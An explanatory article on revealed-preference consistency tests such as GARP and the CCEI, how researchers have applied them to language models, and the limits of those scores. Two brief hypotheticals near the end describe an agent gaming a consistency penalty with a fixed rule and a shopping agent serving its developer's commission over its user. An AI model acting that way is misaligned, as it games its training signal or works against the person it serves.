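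To state the rule in general, let $x_t$ be the bundle of goods chosen in round $t$ and $p_t$ the prices in that round, so that $p_t\cdot x_t$ is what the bundle cost. The bundle $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to another bundle $x_s$ if the chooser could have afforded $x_s$ at the time:

$$p_t\cdot x_s\le p_t\cdot x_t$$

The preference is strict if $x_s$ would have cost less, because the chooser could then have bought $x_s$ and a bit more of something else.

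Revealed preference can also be indirect. If a chooser reveals a preference for $x_1$ over $x_2$ in one round and for $x_2$ over $x_3$ in another, then $x_1$ is indirectly revealed preferred to $x_3$, even if $x_3$ was too expensive in the first round. Write $x_t\,R\,x_s$ when such a chain, of any length, leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. GARP then requires that

$$x_t\,R\,x_s\quad\text{implies}\quad p_s\cdot x_t\ge p_s\cdot x_s$$

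In words, if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, then $x_t$ must have cost at least as much as $x_s$ in the round when the chooser picked $x_s$. The rice and beans choices break this rule in both directions.

Under GARP, a model can pick two different bundles at the same prices and budget without being inconsistent, provided each bundle uses up the whole budget, because the model may be indifferent between them.

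Chen and colleagues point out that comparing choices in pairs is enough when there are only two goods, so chains matter only when there are three or more. For 25 rounds, that means 300 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

### Afriat's theorem

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave. Roughly, an agent with such a function prefers more to less and mixtures to extremes.

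The proof turns the search for a utility function into a search for a few numbers. For each round, the tester needs a number $u_t$, the utility of the chosen bundle, and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the utility of having a little more money to spend in that round. Andrews gives the condition that they must satisfy for every pair of rounds:

$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,(p_t\cdot x_s-p_t\cdot x_t)$$

The right-hand side is the extra cost of $x_s$ over $x_t$, converted into utility. If $x_s$ would have been cheaper, it has to be worse than $x_t$ by at least the value of the money saved.

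For the rice and beans, the two conditions are

$$u_2-u_1\le-0.5\,\lambda_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_1-u_2\le-0.2\,\lambda_2$$

The first requires day 1's basket to be better than day 2's, and the second requires the reverse, so no numbers satisfy both. When suitable numbers exist, the tester can build a utility function from them by giving each bundle $x$ the lowest value of $u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)$ across the rounds.

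Many other utility functions usually fit the same choices, so the test doesn't settle what the model was maximising.

### Computing the CCEI

GARP is pass or fail, so a chooser who wastes a penny fails along with one who wastes half the budget. The CCEI distinguishes between them. It uses a relaxed version of GARP that counts a comparison only if the rejected bundle would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the chooser spent:

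$$p_t\cdot x_s\le e\,(p_t\cdot x_t)$$

Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, which makes contradictions rarer. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which the choices satisfy the relaxed rule. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this number the Afriat Efficiency Index and likens an $e$ of 0.95 to a consumer throwing away 5 percent of their budget.

In the example, day 2's basket would have cost 0.5 of the budget on day 1, and day 1's basket would have cost 0.8 of the budget on day 2. When $e$ is above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, the day 2 comparison holds only as a tie, but the day 1 comparison is still strict, so the choices still fail. Below 0.8, the day 2 comparison no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is the boundary value, 0.8.

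The score is 0.8 and not 0.5 because removing either comparison is enough to break the cycle, and the day 2 comparison goes first. A set of 25 choices may contain many cycles, and $e$ has to fall until it has broken all of them. The index is therefore

$$\text{CCEI}=\min\left\{1,\ \min_{\text{cycles}}\ \max_{(t,s)\,\in\,\text{cycle}}\frac{p_t\cdot x_s}{p_t\cdot x_t}\right\}$$

The worst cycle alone determines the CCEI, so the score doesn't measure the share of choices that were wrong. A model with one serious contradiction in 25 rounds gets the same score as a model with dozens of equally serious ones. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives the usual reading of a score of 0.9, which is that the chooser wastes up to 10 percent of each budget through inconsistency, although economists dispute what the index measures.

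The CCEI can equal 1 even though the choices fail GARP if a cycle contains an exact tie. Andrews proves that this has zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the chooser spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own round.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human subjects

Chen and colleagues were the first to give this test to a language model. In their risk questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out. In a typical question, each point in asset A would return $0.80 and each point in asset B $0.20. If the model put 90 points in A and 10 in B, it would have an equal chance of receiving $72 or $2.

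The two "goods" here are dollars if A pays and dollars if B pays. The price of each is the number of points needed to get one dollar, which is 1.25 for A and 5 for B. The other questions worked the same way. The goods were money now and money in a month in the questions about time, money for oneself and money for a stranger in those about sharing, and meat and tomatoes in those about food.

The researchers drew new returns for each of the 25 rounds. They also tried two variations, one that reworded the prices and one that replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options. They randomly assigned the 347 human subjects, a representative US sample, to the original version or one of the variations, so the human scores below come from only some of them. All figures are average CCEIs.

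| Domain | People, original | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, GPT-3.5 had no GARP violations in 81 to 95 of its 100 runs, depending on the domain. Its consistency score was only 0.012 to 0.036 higher than that of the human subjects, who were unusually consistent compared with the average of 0.918 in earlier human experiments. Simulated subjects who chose at random almost always violated GARP.

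Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the scores of the valid runs, but the share of invalid responses reached 9.8 percent. Asking the model to decide as a young child or as someone with a college education made no clear difference either.

### The same budgets in different words

The reworded questions gave points per dollar instead of dollars per point. "Every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became, in effect, "every 1.25 points returns 1 dollar". Rounding to two decimal places shifted some prices by up to half a percent, but otherwise the model could choose from the same bundles as before.

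Its average score nevertheless fell by about 0.10 for risk and food, 0.11 for time and 0.30 for sharing. In the sharing domain, 88 of the 100 runs scored below 0.9. The human subjects' consistency also fell, but by less than the model's.

A utility function assigns values to payoffs, which the new wording didn't change. If GPT-3.5 had been maximising a stable utility function over dollars or tomatoes, it would have made the same choices under either wording and received the same score. The near-perfect original scores therefore reflect how the model behaved when prices were quoted one way, and aren't evidence of a preference it would apply whenever it faced those budgets. This would be a practical problem for a principal, because real prices are quoted both ways. A currency exchange might quote dollars per pound or pounds per dollar, and an agent that handles money well with only one of these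 isn't safe to leave unsupervised with the other.

Chen and colleagues checked the model's understanding of the reworded version too, and it correctly divided 90 points by 1.25 to get $72. Poor comprehension therefore isn't an obvious explanation. The model could convert points to dollars when asked for a payoff, but it didn't reliably use that conversion when choosing.

In two of the researchers' sample replies, the model divided 100 points between today and next month, with each point returning $0.80 today or $0.20 next month. In the original wording, it put 75 points on today, for $60 now and $5 later. In the new wording, it put only 40 points on today, for $32 now and $12 later. It said the first answer balanced immediate and future returns, and the second balanced immediate liquidity and future gains.

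GARP wouldn't count those two answers as a contradiction, since both use the whole budget and the model might be indifferent between them. More importantly, Chen and colleagues calculated each CCEI within a single wording, so a model could score 1 under both wordings and still choose differently in each. The fall in the scores shows that the answers to the reworded questions were also less consistent with each other. Andrews suggests describing the same formal problem in several ways and pooling the answers, so that contradictions between wordings count as well.

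Chen and colleagues also used a correlation to measure whether GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose, with −1 meaning that it always did. With the original wording, the model averaged between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. With the prices reworded, it averaged −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for time, −0.50 for food and +0.27 for sharing. The positive correlation for sharing means that the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever good had become more expensive.

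The researchers suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the question looked unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always put 50 points on each good would have a CCEI of 1. Spending a fixed share of the budget on each good maximises an ordinary utility function. The model's correlation would be −1, since 50 points buy less of a good when its price goes up.

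The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from the original version suggest another possibility. They fitted a utility function with a weight $\alpha$ on one good and a curvature $\rho$, which governs how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, $\alpha$ was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains and $\rho$ was between 0.47 and 0.52. So it valued a stranger's money about as much as its own and tomatoes about as much as meat. With equal weights, if the returns per point are $M$ and $N$, a chooser who maximises this function divides the points in the ratio

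$$\frac{\text{points on A}}{\text{points on B}}=\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and the chooser divides the points in proportion to the returns. Returns of 0.8 and 0.2 give a split of 80 points and 20. GPT-3.5's original choices were therefore close to what a model would produce if it split the points in proportion to the two numbers in the question, without considering what the goods were.

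In the reworded question, the two numbers are 1.25 and 5, and the same habit would put 80 points on the worse asset. The model would then buy equal amounts of both goods at any prices, so relative amounts would not correlate with relative prices. That is close to what the researchers found for risk and time. A model that followed this habit strictly would still get a CCEI of 1, so GPT-3.5 must have been mixing it with something else, perhaps the even splits the researchers suspect. The published averages can't confirm this account, but a new experiment could test it by stating both numbers for each good.

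The version with 11 options is harder to interpret because it changed more than the wording. The model had to pick the best option from a list of payoff pairs, such as $72 and $2, that included only every tenth point on the budget line. The standard GARP test assumes that the chooser could have had any affordable bundle, so a chooser with sensible preferences can fail it just because the bundle they wanted wasn't on the list. This could explain some of the fall in consistency. But GPT-3.5 also picked the extreme options much more often than before, which the coarser list doesn't explain.

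### Newer models and other prompts

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on four newer models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two of the four researchers who ran the GPT-3.5 study also worked on this one. It covered only the risk and sharing domains, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs.

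In the standard version, the model answered one question at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in its context. In a second version, it received all 25 questions in one prompt. In a third, it chose from 21 options instead of dividing the points freely.

| Model | Domain | One at a time | All 25 at once | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
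| | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly consistent in all three formats. The two small models were about as consistent as people when they answered one question at a time, but clearly less consistent in the other two formats. Putting the same questions in one prompt lowered Qwen's score on risk from 0.980 to 0.739, a drop that a buyer who saw only the first score would not know to expect.

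Wang and colleagues conclude that progress between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o eliminated the harm from listing options. That is plausible, but they also used a finer list than the earlier study, with 21 options instead of 11. GPT-4o's score of 1.000 at least shows that listing options needn't produce contradictions.

They suggest that the small models did worse when given all the questions at once because that format gives less support for reasoning step by step. As in the GPT-3.5 study, the model had its earlier answers in context in both formats, which may have raised its consistency.

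The researchers also tried several smaller changes. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference to any of the four models. Mentioning a hypothetical payment had no substantial effect, but Qwen's consistency fell as the stakes rose. The researchers also gave the models 14 personas, including occupations with descriptions of the work. None of the 112 comparisons with the standard version showed a significant change in the CCEI.

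That conflicts with *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025), which reported that expert roles made a model far less consistent. Wen instructed o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to act as a "biotechnology expert", an "economist" or a basic agent with no speciality. The average CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist. The basic agent scored 0.916, and a second version of the basic agent scored 0.850.

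The direction of this result may be right, but the numbers have problems. Wen lists GARP violations for the biotechnology expert in what appear to be 88 of 100 runs. The other 12 would each have a CCEI of 1, so the 88 would have to average less than 0.01 for the overall average to be 0.127. With the price range that Chen and colleagues used, a model that spends its whole budget can't score below 0.1. Either Wen's prices varied much more than theirs, or the agent left points unspent, or there is a mistake in the calculation. Wen's table also gives GPT-3.5's average in Chen and colleagues' study as 0.873, but they reported 0.997 or higher in every domain.

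Wen attributes this to experts pursuing the goals of their field, such as safety, at the expense of economic rationality. But GARP allows any stable goal, so an agent that always put safety first would easily pass a consistency test. To fail, the agent has to apply its goal differently from one round to the next. The basic agent was also inconsistent, with violations in 99 of its 100 runs. Wen describes starting each round in a new conversation. If a "round" is each of the 25 decisions, the model couldn't copy its earlier answers, which might help explain why even the basic agent did worse than GPT-3.5.

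*PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing agents, reports perfect scores of 1.0 for GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3 on a 25-round investment task, and scores from 0.2 to 0.74 for the older Llama 3. However, the project's description defines the budget as the points in each asset multiplied by their dollar returns, which gives the payoff rather than the amount spent. If the code does the same, a model that sensibly moved points to the better-paying asset would appear to buy more of the more expensive asset, and a model that ignored the returns and always split its points evenly would score 1.0.

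Budget tests can also cover subjects other than money and food. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how far they agreed with five moral claims, including the claim that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose from 100 combinations of answers. A budget-like constraint limited the combinations, so changing one answer usually meant changing another.

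Seror didn't require perfect consistency, because a random list may leave out the combination that a model would have liked best. A model passed if it was more consistent than 95 percent of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models passed, compared with about two expected by luck alone. So at least some of the models had fairly stable moral preferences, but for the other 32 the test couldn't rule out random choice at the 95 percent level. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B passed, while many larger models didn't.

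*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes results in this area as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. The budget experiments include no models from after the first half of 2025, so their scores may not hold for current models. Andrews's summary of the evidence, updated in August 2026, lists Wen and Seror as the follow-ups to the original study and mentions no repeat of that study on a 2026 model. Buchanan and Foster tested portfolio choices in 2026, but with other measures of consistency.

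Newer models can still give conflicting answers when the form of a question changes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models on a task without a budget. The models often chose one gamble but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Wang and colleagues did use budgets, but they didn't test the price rewording that made GPT-3.5's choices less consistent. Even GPT-4o's near-perfect scores therefore don't show whether it would choose the same bundles when a question gives points per dollar instead of dollars per point.

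## What a high consistency score does and does not show

An agent can make very bad choices and still get a perfect consistency score. Suppose an agent repeatedly divides 100 points between two assets, only one of which will pay out, and puts every point in asset A regardless of the prices. Someone who ranked bundles mainly by how much of A they contain would make the same choices, so the agent's choices satisfy GARP and its CCEI is 1.

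Now suppose that A and B are equally likely to pay, and that a point buys $0.50 of A or $1 of B. The agent takes a 50% chance of $50 when it could have had a 50% chance of $100, which no one who wants more money would do.

### Adding the odds to the test

GARP does not detect this mistake because it treats dollars received when asset A pays and dollars received when asset B pays as different goods, like rice and beans. Someone may prefer a little rice to a lot of beans. But a dollar is worth the same whichever asset pays it, so when both assets are equally likely to pay, only the amounts should matter.

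Economists add this requirement through first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay more than any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, gave investors a menu that included one option paying 20 on heads and 40 on tails, and another paying 40 on heads and 30 on tails. Neither option pays more on both sides of the coin, but the second dominates because both have an even chance of paying 40, and the second otherwise pays 30 instead of 20.

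*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes a stricter version of GARP that uses this idea. If a chooser buys $x_t$ when it could have afforded some bundle $z$, and $z$ dominates $y$, then the choice reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $y$, even if $y$ was too expensive. The agent that always buys A chose $50 of A when it could have afforded $100 of B, which dominates $50 of A. Its choice therefore reveals a strict preference for $50 of A over itself, which is a contradiction. This single decision violates the stricter version, whereas a violation of ordinary GARP requires at least two.

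With even odds, $50 of B is exactly as good as $50 of A, and the agent could have bought it for 50 points instead of the 100 it spent. This one decision therefore lowers the agent's score on a stricter version of the CCEI to 0.5, while its ordinary CCEI score stays at 1.

Dziewulski and colleagues also describe a version for choices over time, in which an impatient chooser should prefer to receive the larger of two payments first. Dividing money with a stranger has no obvious equivalent, because a generous person and a selfish one can reasonably disagree about who should get the larger share.

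People with a perfect CCEI of 1 often fail the stricter test. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examined three experiments in which people divided money between two assets, and counted how often they bought more of the expensive asset than the cheaper one. On average, subjects did this in 24 to 34 percent of their choices, depending on the experiment, and those with a CCEI of 1 did it in 22 to 36 percent. A perfect score was therefore almost no help in predicting how often a person made this mistake.

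But a lower score on a stricter test doesn't always mean that someone has made a mistake. *Ever since Ellsberg* calculated several scores for 154 people who each made 50 choices among three assets. The subjects knew that one asset had a one in three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. The table shows two of the subjects.

| Requirement | Subject 340 | Subject 612 |
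|---|---|---|
| Some utility function explains the choices | 0.943 | 0.934 |
| It also respects dominance, given the known odds | 0.928 | 0.848 |
| It is expected utility with equal odds for all three assets | 0.660 | 0.750 |

Subject 340 bought nearly equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds, so the payoff was almost the same whichever of them paid. This looks like a dislike of unknown odds, which a principal might share. Subject 612 lost more at the second step, which adds only the requirement to avoid dominated gambles, so this loss is easier to call an error.

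### Is a score of 0.8 a waste of 20 percent?

Freer and colleagues used a version of the CCEI to rate the quality of experts, and investors saw the ratings before deciding whether to let an expert choose for them. They describe the index as, roughly speaking, "money left on the table". If that were right, a principal could use the score to see how much money inconsistency costs.

Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this reading is wrong. Waste means paying more than necessary for something, so calculating it requires knowing what the consumer was trying to get. That goal can't be utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function explains choices that violate GARP.

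The consumer may simply have wanted the baskets they bought. The earlier example of rice and beans, which has a CCEI of 0.8, uses the same numbers as one of Echenique's. The shopper spent £2 over two days. Buying both baskets at the second day's prices would have cost £1.80, which is 10 percent less. Buying each basket on the other day would have cost £1.30, which is 35 percent less. Neither saving matches the 20 percent by which the CCEI falls short of 1.

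Echenique's other main objection is that the CCEI can give the same score to agents that are inconsistent to very different degrees. In one example, Alice and Bob each have two sets of preferences, one that puts 10 percent of the budget into the first good and 90 percent into the second, and one that does the reverse. Alice departs from her usual preference in only one period of ten, while Bob switches every period. Suppose the goods are tea and coffee and the budget is £60.

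| Periods | Tea price | Coffee price | Alice buys | Bob buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | £2 | £6 | 3 tea, 9 coffee | 3 tea, 9 coffee |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | £3 | £3 | 2 tea, 18 coffee | 18 tea, 2 coffee |
| 10 | £3 | £3 | 18 tea, 2 coffee | 18 tea, 2 coffee |

In the odd periods, the basket of 18 tea and 2 coffee would have cost £48, or 0.8 of the budget. In period 10, the basket of 3 tea and 9 coffee would have cost £36, or 0.6 of the budget. These two purchases contradict each other until the budgets shrink to just under 0.8 of their original size. All of Bob's cycles are of this kind, so his CCEI is 0.8.

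Alice's score is also 0.8. Her usual purchases are consistent with each other, but her purchase in period 10 conflicts with her purchase in every odd period. Alice has five contradictory pairs of periods and Bob has 25, but all the pairs involve the same two baskets, so shrinking the budgets by the same amount removes every contradiction for both of them.

Echenique gives another example of an agent with less stable preferences getting a higher score. One agent splits its money evenly between two goods in one period and between two other goods in the next, and its CCEI is about 0.42. Another spends almost everything on one good and then almost everything on a different one, and its CCEI is about 0.5. Echenique calls the second agent less stable because the straight-line distance between its two sets of spending shares is greater. But both agents move almost all their money to different goods,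 so they are equally unstable when measured by the share of money moved. The comparison between Alice and Bob is more convincing because it only requires counting how often each one switches.

### What Polisson and Quah's defence establishes

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the CCEI has a clear meaning as a measure of cost efficiency. A consumer is cost efficient if they reach each period's level of utility as cheaply as possible. Leaving aside tiny differences at the boundary, a CCEI of 0.8 then means two things:

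- For at least one utility function, there is no period in which the consumer could have reached the same utility for more than 20 percent less.
- For every ordinary utility function, there is at least one period in which they could have reached the same utility for about 20 percent less, or even more cheaply.

The 20 percent is the saving available in the worst period under the utility function most favorable to the consumer, not a share of total income.

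Suppose that Alice's usual preference is her real one, with utility equal to $\text{tea}^{0.1}\times\text{coffee}^{0.9}$. In period 10, she spent £60 on a basket when one she liked just as much would have cost about £10. She wasted about £50 in that period and nothing in the other nine, or 8 percent of her total spending. If Bob's real preference is the same, he wasted £50 in each of five periods, or 41 percent of his total. Both have a CCEI of 0.8 because the index uses the utility function that makes each person's choices look most efficient, instead of the one we assumed.

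Polisson and Quah also explain why a shopper who could have saved money by swapping purchases between days isn't necessarily cost-inefficient. Suppose a shopper buys one unit each of two foods when both cost £1, and two units of each when both cost £2. Swapping the baskets would cut total spending by 20 percent, but the choices satisfy GARP. The second purchase might be for a festival, when the shopper wants more food despite the higher prices. Cost efficiency is measured with the level of utility in each period held fixed, so the missed saving doesn't count as waste.

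The two sides agree on more than it may seem. Echenique recommends an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's wording to researchers who use the index. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and their account gives it an exact meaning. But as the example of Alice and Bob shows, an agent with a higher score isn't necessarily inconsistent less often and doesn't necessarily lose less money overall. A principal who wants to know either of those things needs another measure.

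### Counting contradictions in other ways

The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from an inconsistent agent. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives the formula for a cycle of $m$ choices, where $x_{m+1}$ is the same as $x_1$:

$$\text{MPI}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\cdot(x_i-x_{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\cdot x_i}$$

In period 1, Alice paid £60 for a basket when the one with more tea would have cost £48, so she values swapping the basket with more tea for the one she bought at £12 or more. In period 10, she paid £60 for the basket with more tea when the other would have cost £36, so she values the reverse swap at £24 or more. A trader who charged her £12 for the first swap and £24 for the second would make £36, which is 30 percent of the £120 she spent in the two periods.

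Researchers usually summarise the index by averaging it over the cycles that violate GARP. Consistent choices don't enter the average, and adding more cycles with the same index value doesn't change it. If we count only two-period cycles, Alice and Bob both score 0.30.

Counting every cycle is rarely practical. Kader calculates that 25 choices have more than a trillion potential cycles of length ten alone, and proposes estimating the average from a random sample of cycles. Andrews points out that the index has an advantage over the CCEI because it is positive exactly when GARP fails, even if there is an exact tie. But a tiny change in a choice can make the index jump.

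The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of an agent's choices that are consistent with each other. Alice's choices become consistent if we drop period 10, so she scores 0.9. Bob's become consistent only if we drop five periods, so he scores 0.5. The index measures how often an agent is inconsistent, but a contradiction that costs a penny counts as much as one that costs £50.

The minimum cost index takes account of both. To calculate it, we find the set of revealed preferences with the least money at stake that we can discard to remove every contradiction. We then divide that money by the total spent. For Alice, the set contains five preferences worth £12 each, or £60 out of £600. For Bob, it contains 25, or £300 out of £600.

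| Index | What it counts | Alice | Bob | Registers frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Size of the worst cycle | 0.80 | 0.80 | No |
| Money pump, average over two-period cycles | Typical share of spending that a trader could extract | 0.30 | 0.30 | No |
| Houtman-Maks | Share of choices that fit together | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Minimum cost | Total cost of removing the contradictions | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes, together with size |

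Higher scores mean more consistent choices on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index, while lower scores do on the other two. The minimum cost index also depends on the length of the test. If Bob kept choosing the same way for 20 periods, he would have 100 contradictory pairs and his score would double to 1, although he would be no less consistent. Comparing two agents on this index therefore requires the same number of periods for both.

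Echenique recommends reporting several indices and explaining the drawbacks of each. For a language model that chooses on someone's behalf, the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index make a useful pair. The CCEI reflects how bad the worst contradiction is, and the Houtman-Maks index reflects how many choices must be removed to make the rest consistent.

### How easily could a random chooser pass?

Every index gives a perfect score to an agent that never had a real opportunity to contradict itself. A test's power is the probability that it would detect an agent that isn't maximising anything. Researchers usually measure power by simulating agents that choose at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Becker, who considered such consumers in 1962, and Bronars, who in 1987 measured how often tests would detect them.

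On day 1, a random shopper is equally likely to choose any basket on the budget line, from no rice to 2 kilos. They could afford that basket on day 2 only if it has at most two-thirds of a kilo of rice, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, they could afford their day 2 basket on day 1 only if it has at most two-thirds of a kilo of beans, which also happens a third of the time. A contradiction requires both, so its probability is one in nine, and 89 percent of random shoppers would pass.

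More rounds help quickly. If the shopper faces each pair of prices five times, a contradiction requires at least one such basket on each side, which has a probability of

$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\right)^2\approx 0.75$$

With ten rounds at each pair of prices, the probability is about 97 percent. Real experiments vary the prices more. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports that in one experiment with ten budgets, 23 to 68 percent of simulated choosers satisfied GARP, depending on how the researchers generated the choices.

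Chen and colleagues accounted for power with a measure called predictive success, the observed pass rate minus the pass rate of random choosers. If 95 percent of models pass a test that 89 percent of random choosers also pass, the predictive success is only 6 percentage points.

The budgets also have to cross for a high score to mean much. If one budget can buy everything that another can and more, the purchases may never conflict, however foolish they are. Klemashev and Shananin (2015), in *Positively-homogeneous Konüs-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting*, found that randomly chosen groups of goods usually satisfied GARP in economic data. This is partly because people who get richer each year can often afford last year's basket but couldn't have afforded this year's basket last year.

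A test with only two goods is easier to pass, because it takes three or more goods for every pair of choices to be consistent while a longer cycle of choices is not. *Ever since Ellsberg* describes its 50 rounds with three assets as a stronger test than the same design with two, and only 20 of its 154 subjects had no violations.

Adding many more goods can have the opposite effect on random choosers. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) expresses the cost of one basket at another round's prices as an average of price ratios, weighted by the share of the budget spent on each good. Suppose the budget is fixed and each price is equally likely to be £1 or £2. The ratio between a good's prices in two rounds then averages 1.125, because a doubling adds more than a halving takes away. If a random chooser spreads its money over hundreds of goods, almost every basket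 from another round will be about 12.5 percent over budget. The random chooser will usually pass because there are hardly any affordable alternatives to compare with its choices.

Combining tests raises their power to detect random choices, and tolerating errors lowers it. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices would pass one consistency check 9.1 percent of the time, but all the checks of that kind only 0.05 percent of the time. Allowing one error raises these figures to 25.6 and 0.4 percent.

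Chen and colleagues measured power against uniformly random choice and also by resampling the choices their subjects had actually made. The human choices violated GARP 95.4 to 99.8 percent of the time when resampled, while GPT-3.5's did so only 7.9 to 26.3 percent of the time. A likely reason for GPT-3.5's low rate is that its choices varied so little from run to run that mixing the runs produced few contradictions. Easy budgets are a less likely explanation, because uniformly random choosers almost always violated GARP on the same budgets.

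Power can also differ between subjects who take what looks like the same test. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that shoppers in supermarket data each face their own budgets, so a GARP test is more likely to detect inconsistent choices by some of them than by others. Power also differs between language models when prices are redrawn for each run, although probably by less if there are many rounds.

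Two tests with equal power against random choosers can still differ in how well they catch a particular kind of inconsistency. Echenique describes an agent that switches between two fixed preferences over three goods. Its CCEI is about 0.2 with one pair of price lists, but it has no violations with another pair that attaches the same prices to different goods. Random choosers would do equally well on both pairs, so simulating them wouldn't reveal the difference.

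An agent that always buys A will pass the test no matter how many budgets it faces. A test can therefore have nearly 100 percent power against random choice but no power against a fixed rule that ignores the odds.

### A coherent objective can still be a bad one

Andrews considers tests like GARP more complete than benchmarks that check a few selected properties, because a set of choices that passes GARP contains no hidden violations. A model can pass every check in a selective benchmark and still break a rule that the benchmark doesn't test.

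That completeness depends on what the tester means by rationality. If the tester also requires choices to respect stochastic dominance, this stricter standard exposes the agent that always buys A, and no new choices need to be collected. A pass also covers only the choices the agent has already made. Andrews accepts that the test of GPT-3.5 had enough power for its purpose, but points out that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews suggests, among other things, having a second model look for new problems that the first is likely to get wrong.

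Andrews also discusses a stricter test, which an agent passes if some beliefs about the odds and some utility function for money could together explain its choices. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had applied it to a language model. The agent that always buys A would pass this test too, because buying only A is sensible for someone who is almost certain that A will pay. The tester can tell that this belief is wrong only by knowing the actual odds, which the choices don't reveal.

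This matters for training as well as testing. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training by one minus its CCEI, which would push it towards consistent choices without specifying which preferences it should have. But a model could reduce that penalty to zero by learning to put everything in A. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

A consistent agent may also be pursuing someone else's goal. Suppose a shopping agent always buys whatever earns its developer the most commission. Its objective is stable, so its CCEI would be 1 and no trader could run a money pump against it, but the person it shops for would still end up with the wrong products.

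## Choosing between gambles with stated odds

Suppose an agent can take a sure $50 for its principal or an even chance of $110 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, $55. But a principal whose utility is the square root of the payoff gets a utility of 7.07 from the sure $50 and an expected utility of 5.24 from the gamble. That principal would prefer any sure sum above $27.50 to the gamble.

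Agreement with expected value is a fair test of rationality only if the prompt asks for the highest average payoff. Otherwise, a low score may mean only that the model is cautious.

Expected value is a better standard when the same choice comes up many times. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) describes maximising it as the best long-run policy for repeated play. Over 100 independent rounds, the sure option pays $5,000, while the gamble pays $5,500 on average and more than $5,000 about 82 percent of the time. Even the principal with square-root utility would prefer the 100 gambles if they cared only about the total.

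Many recent models choose by expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models chose between a sure sum and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 percent when it had the lower. Few people would object to this rule with £12 at stake. But an agent that applied it to someone's savings would make bets that many people would refuse to have made for them, and a benchmark based on expected value would mark those bets correct.

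### The axioms behind expected utility

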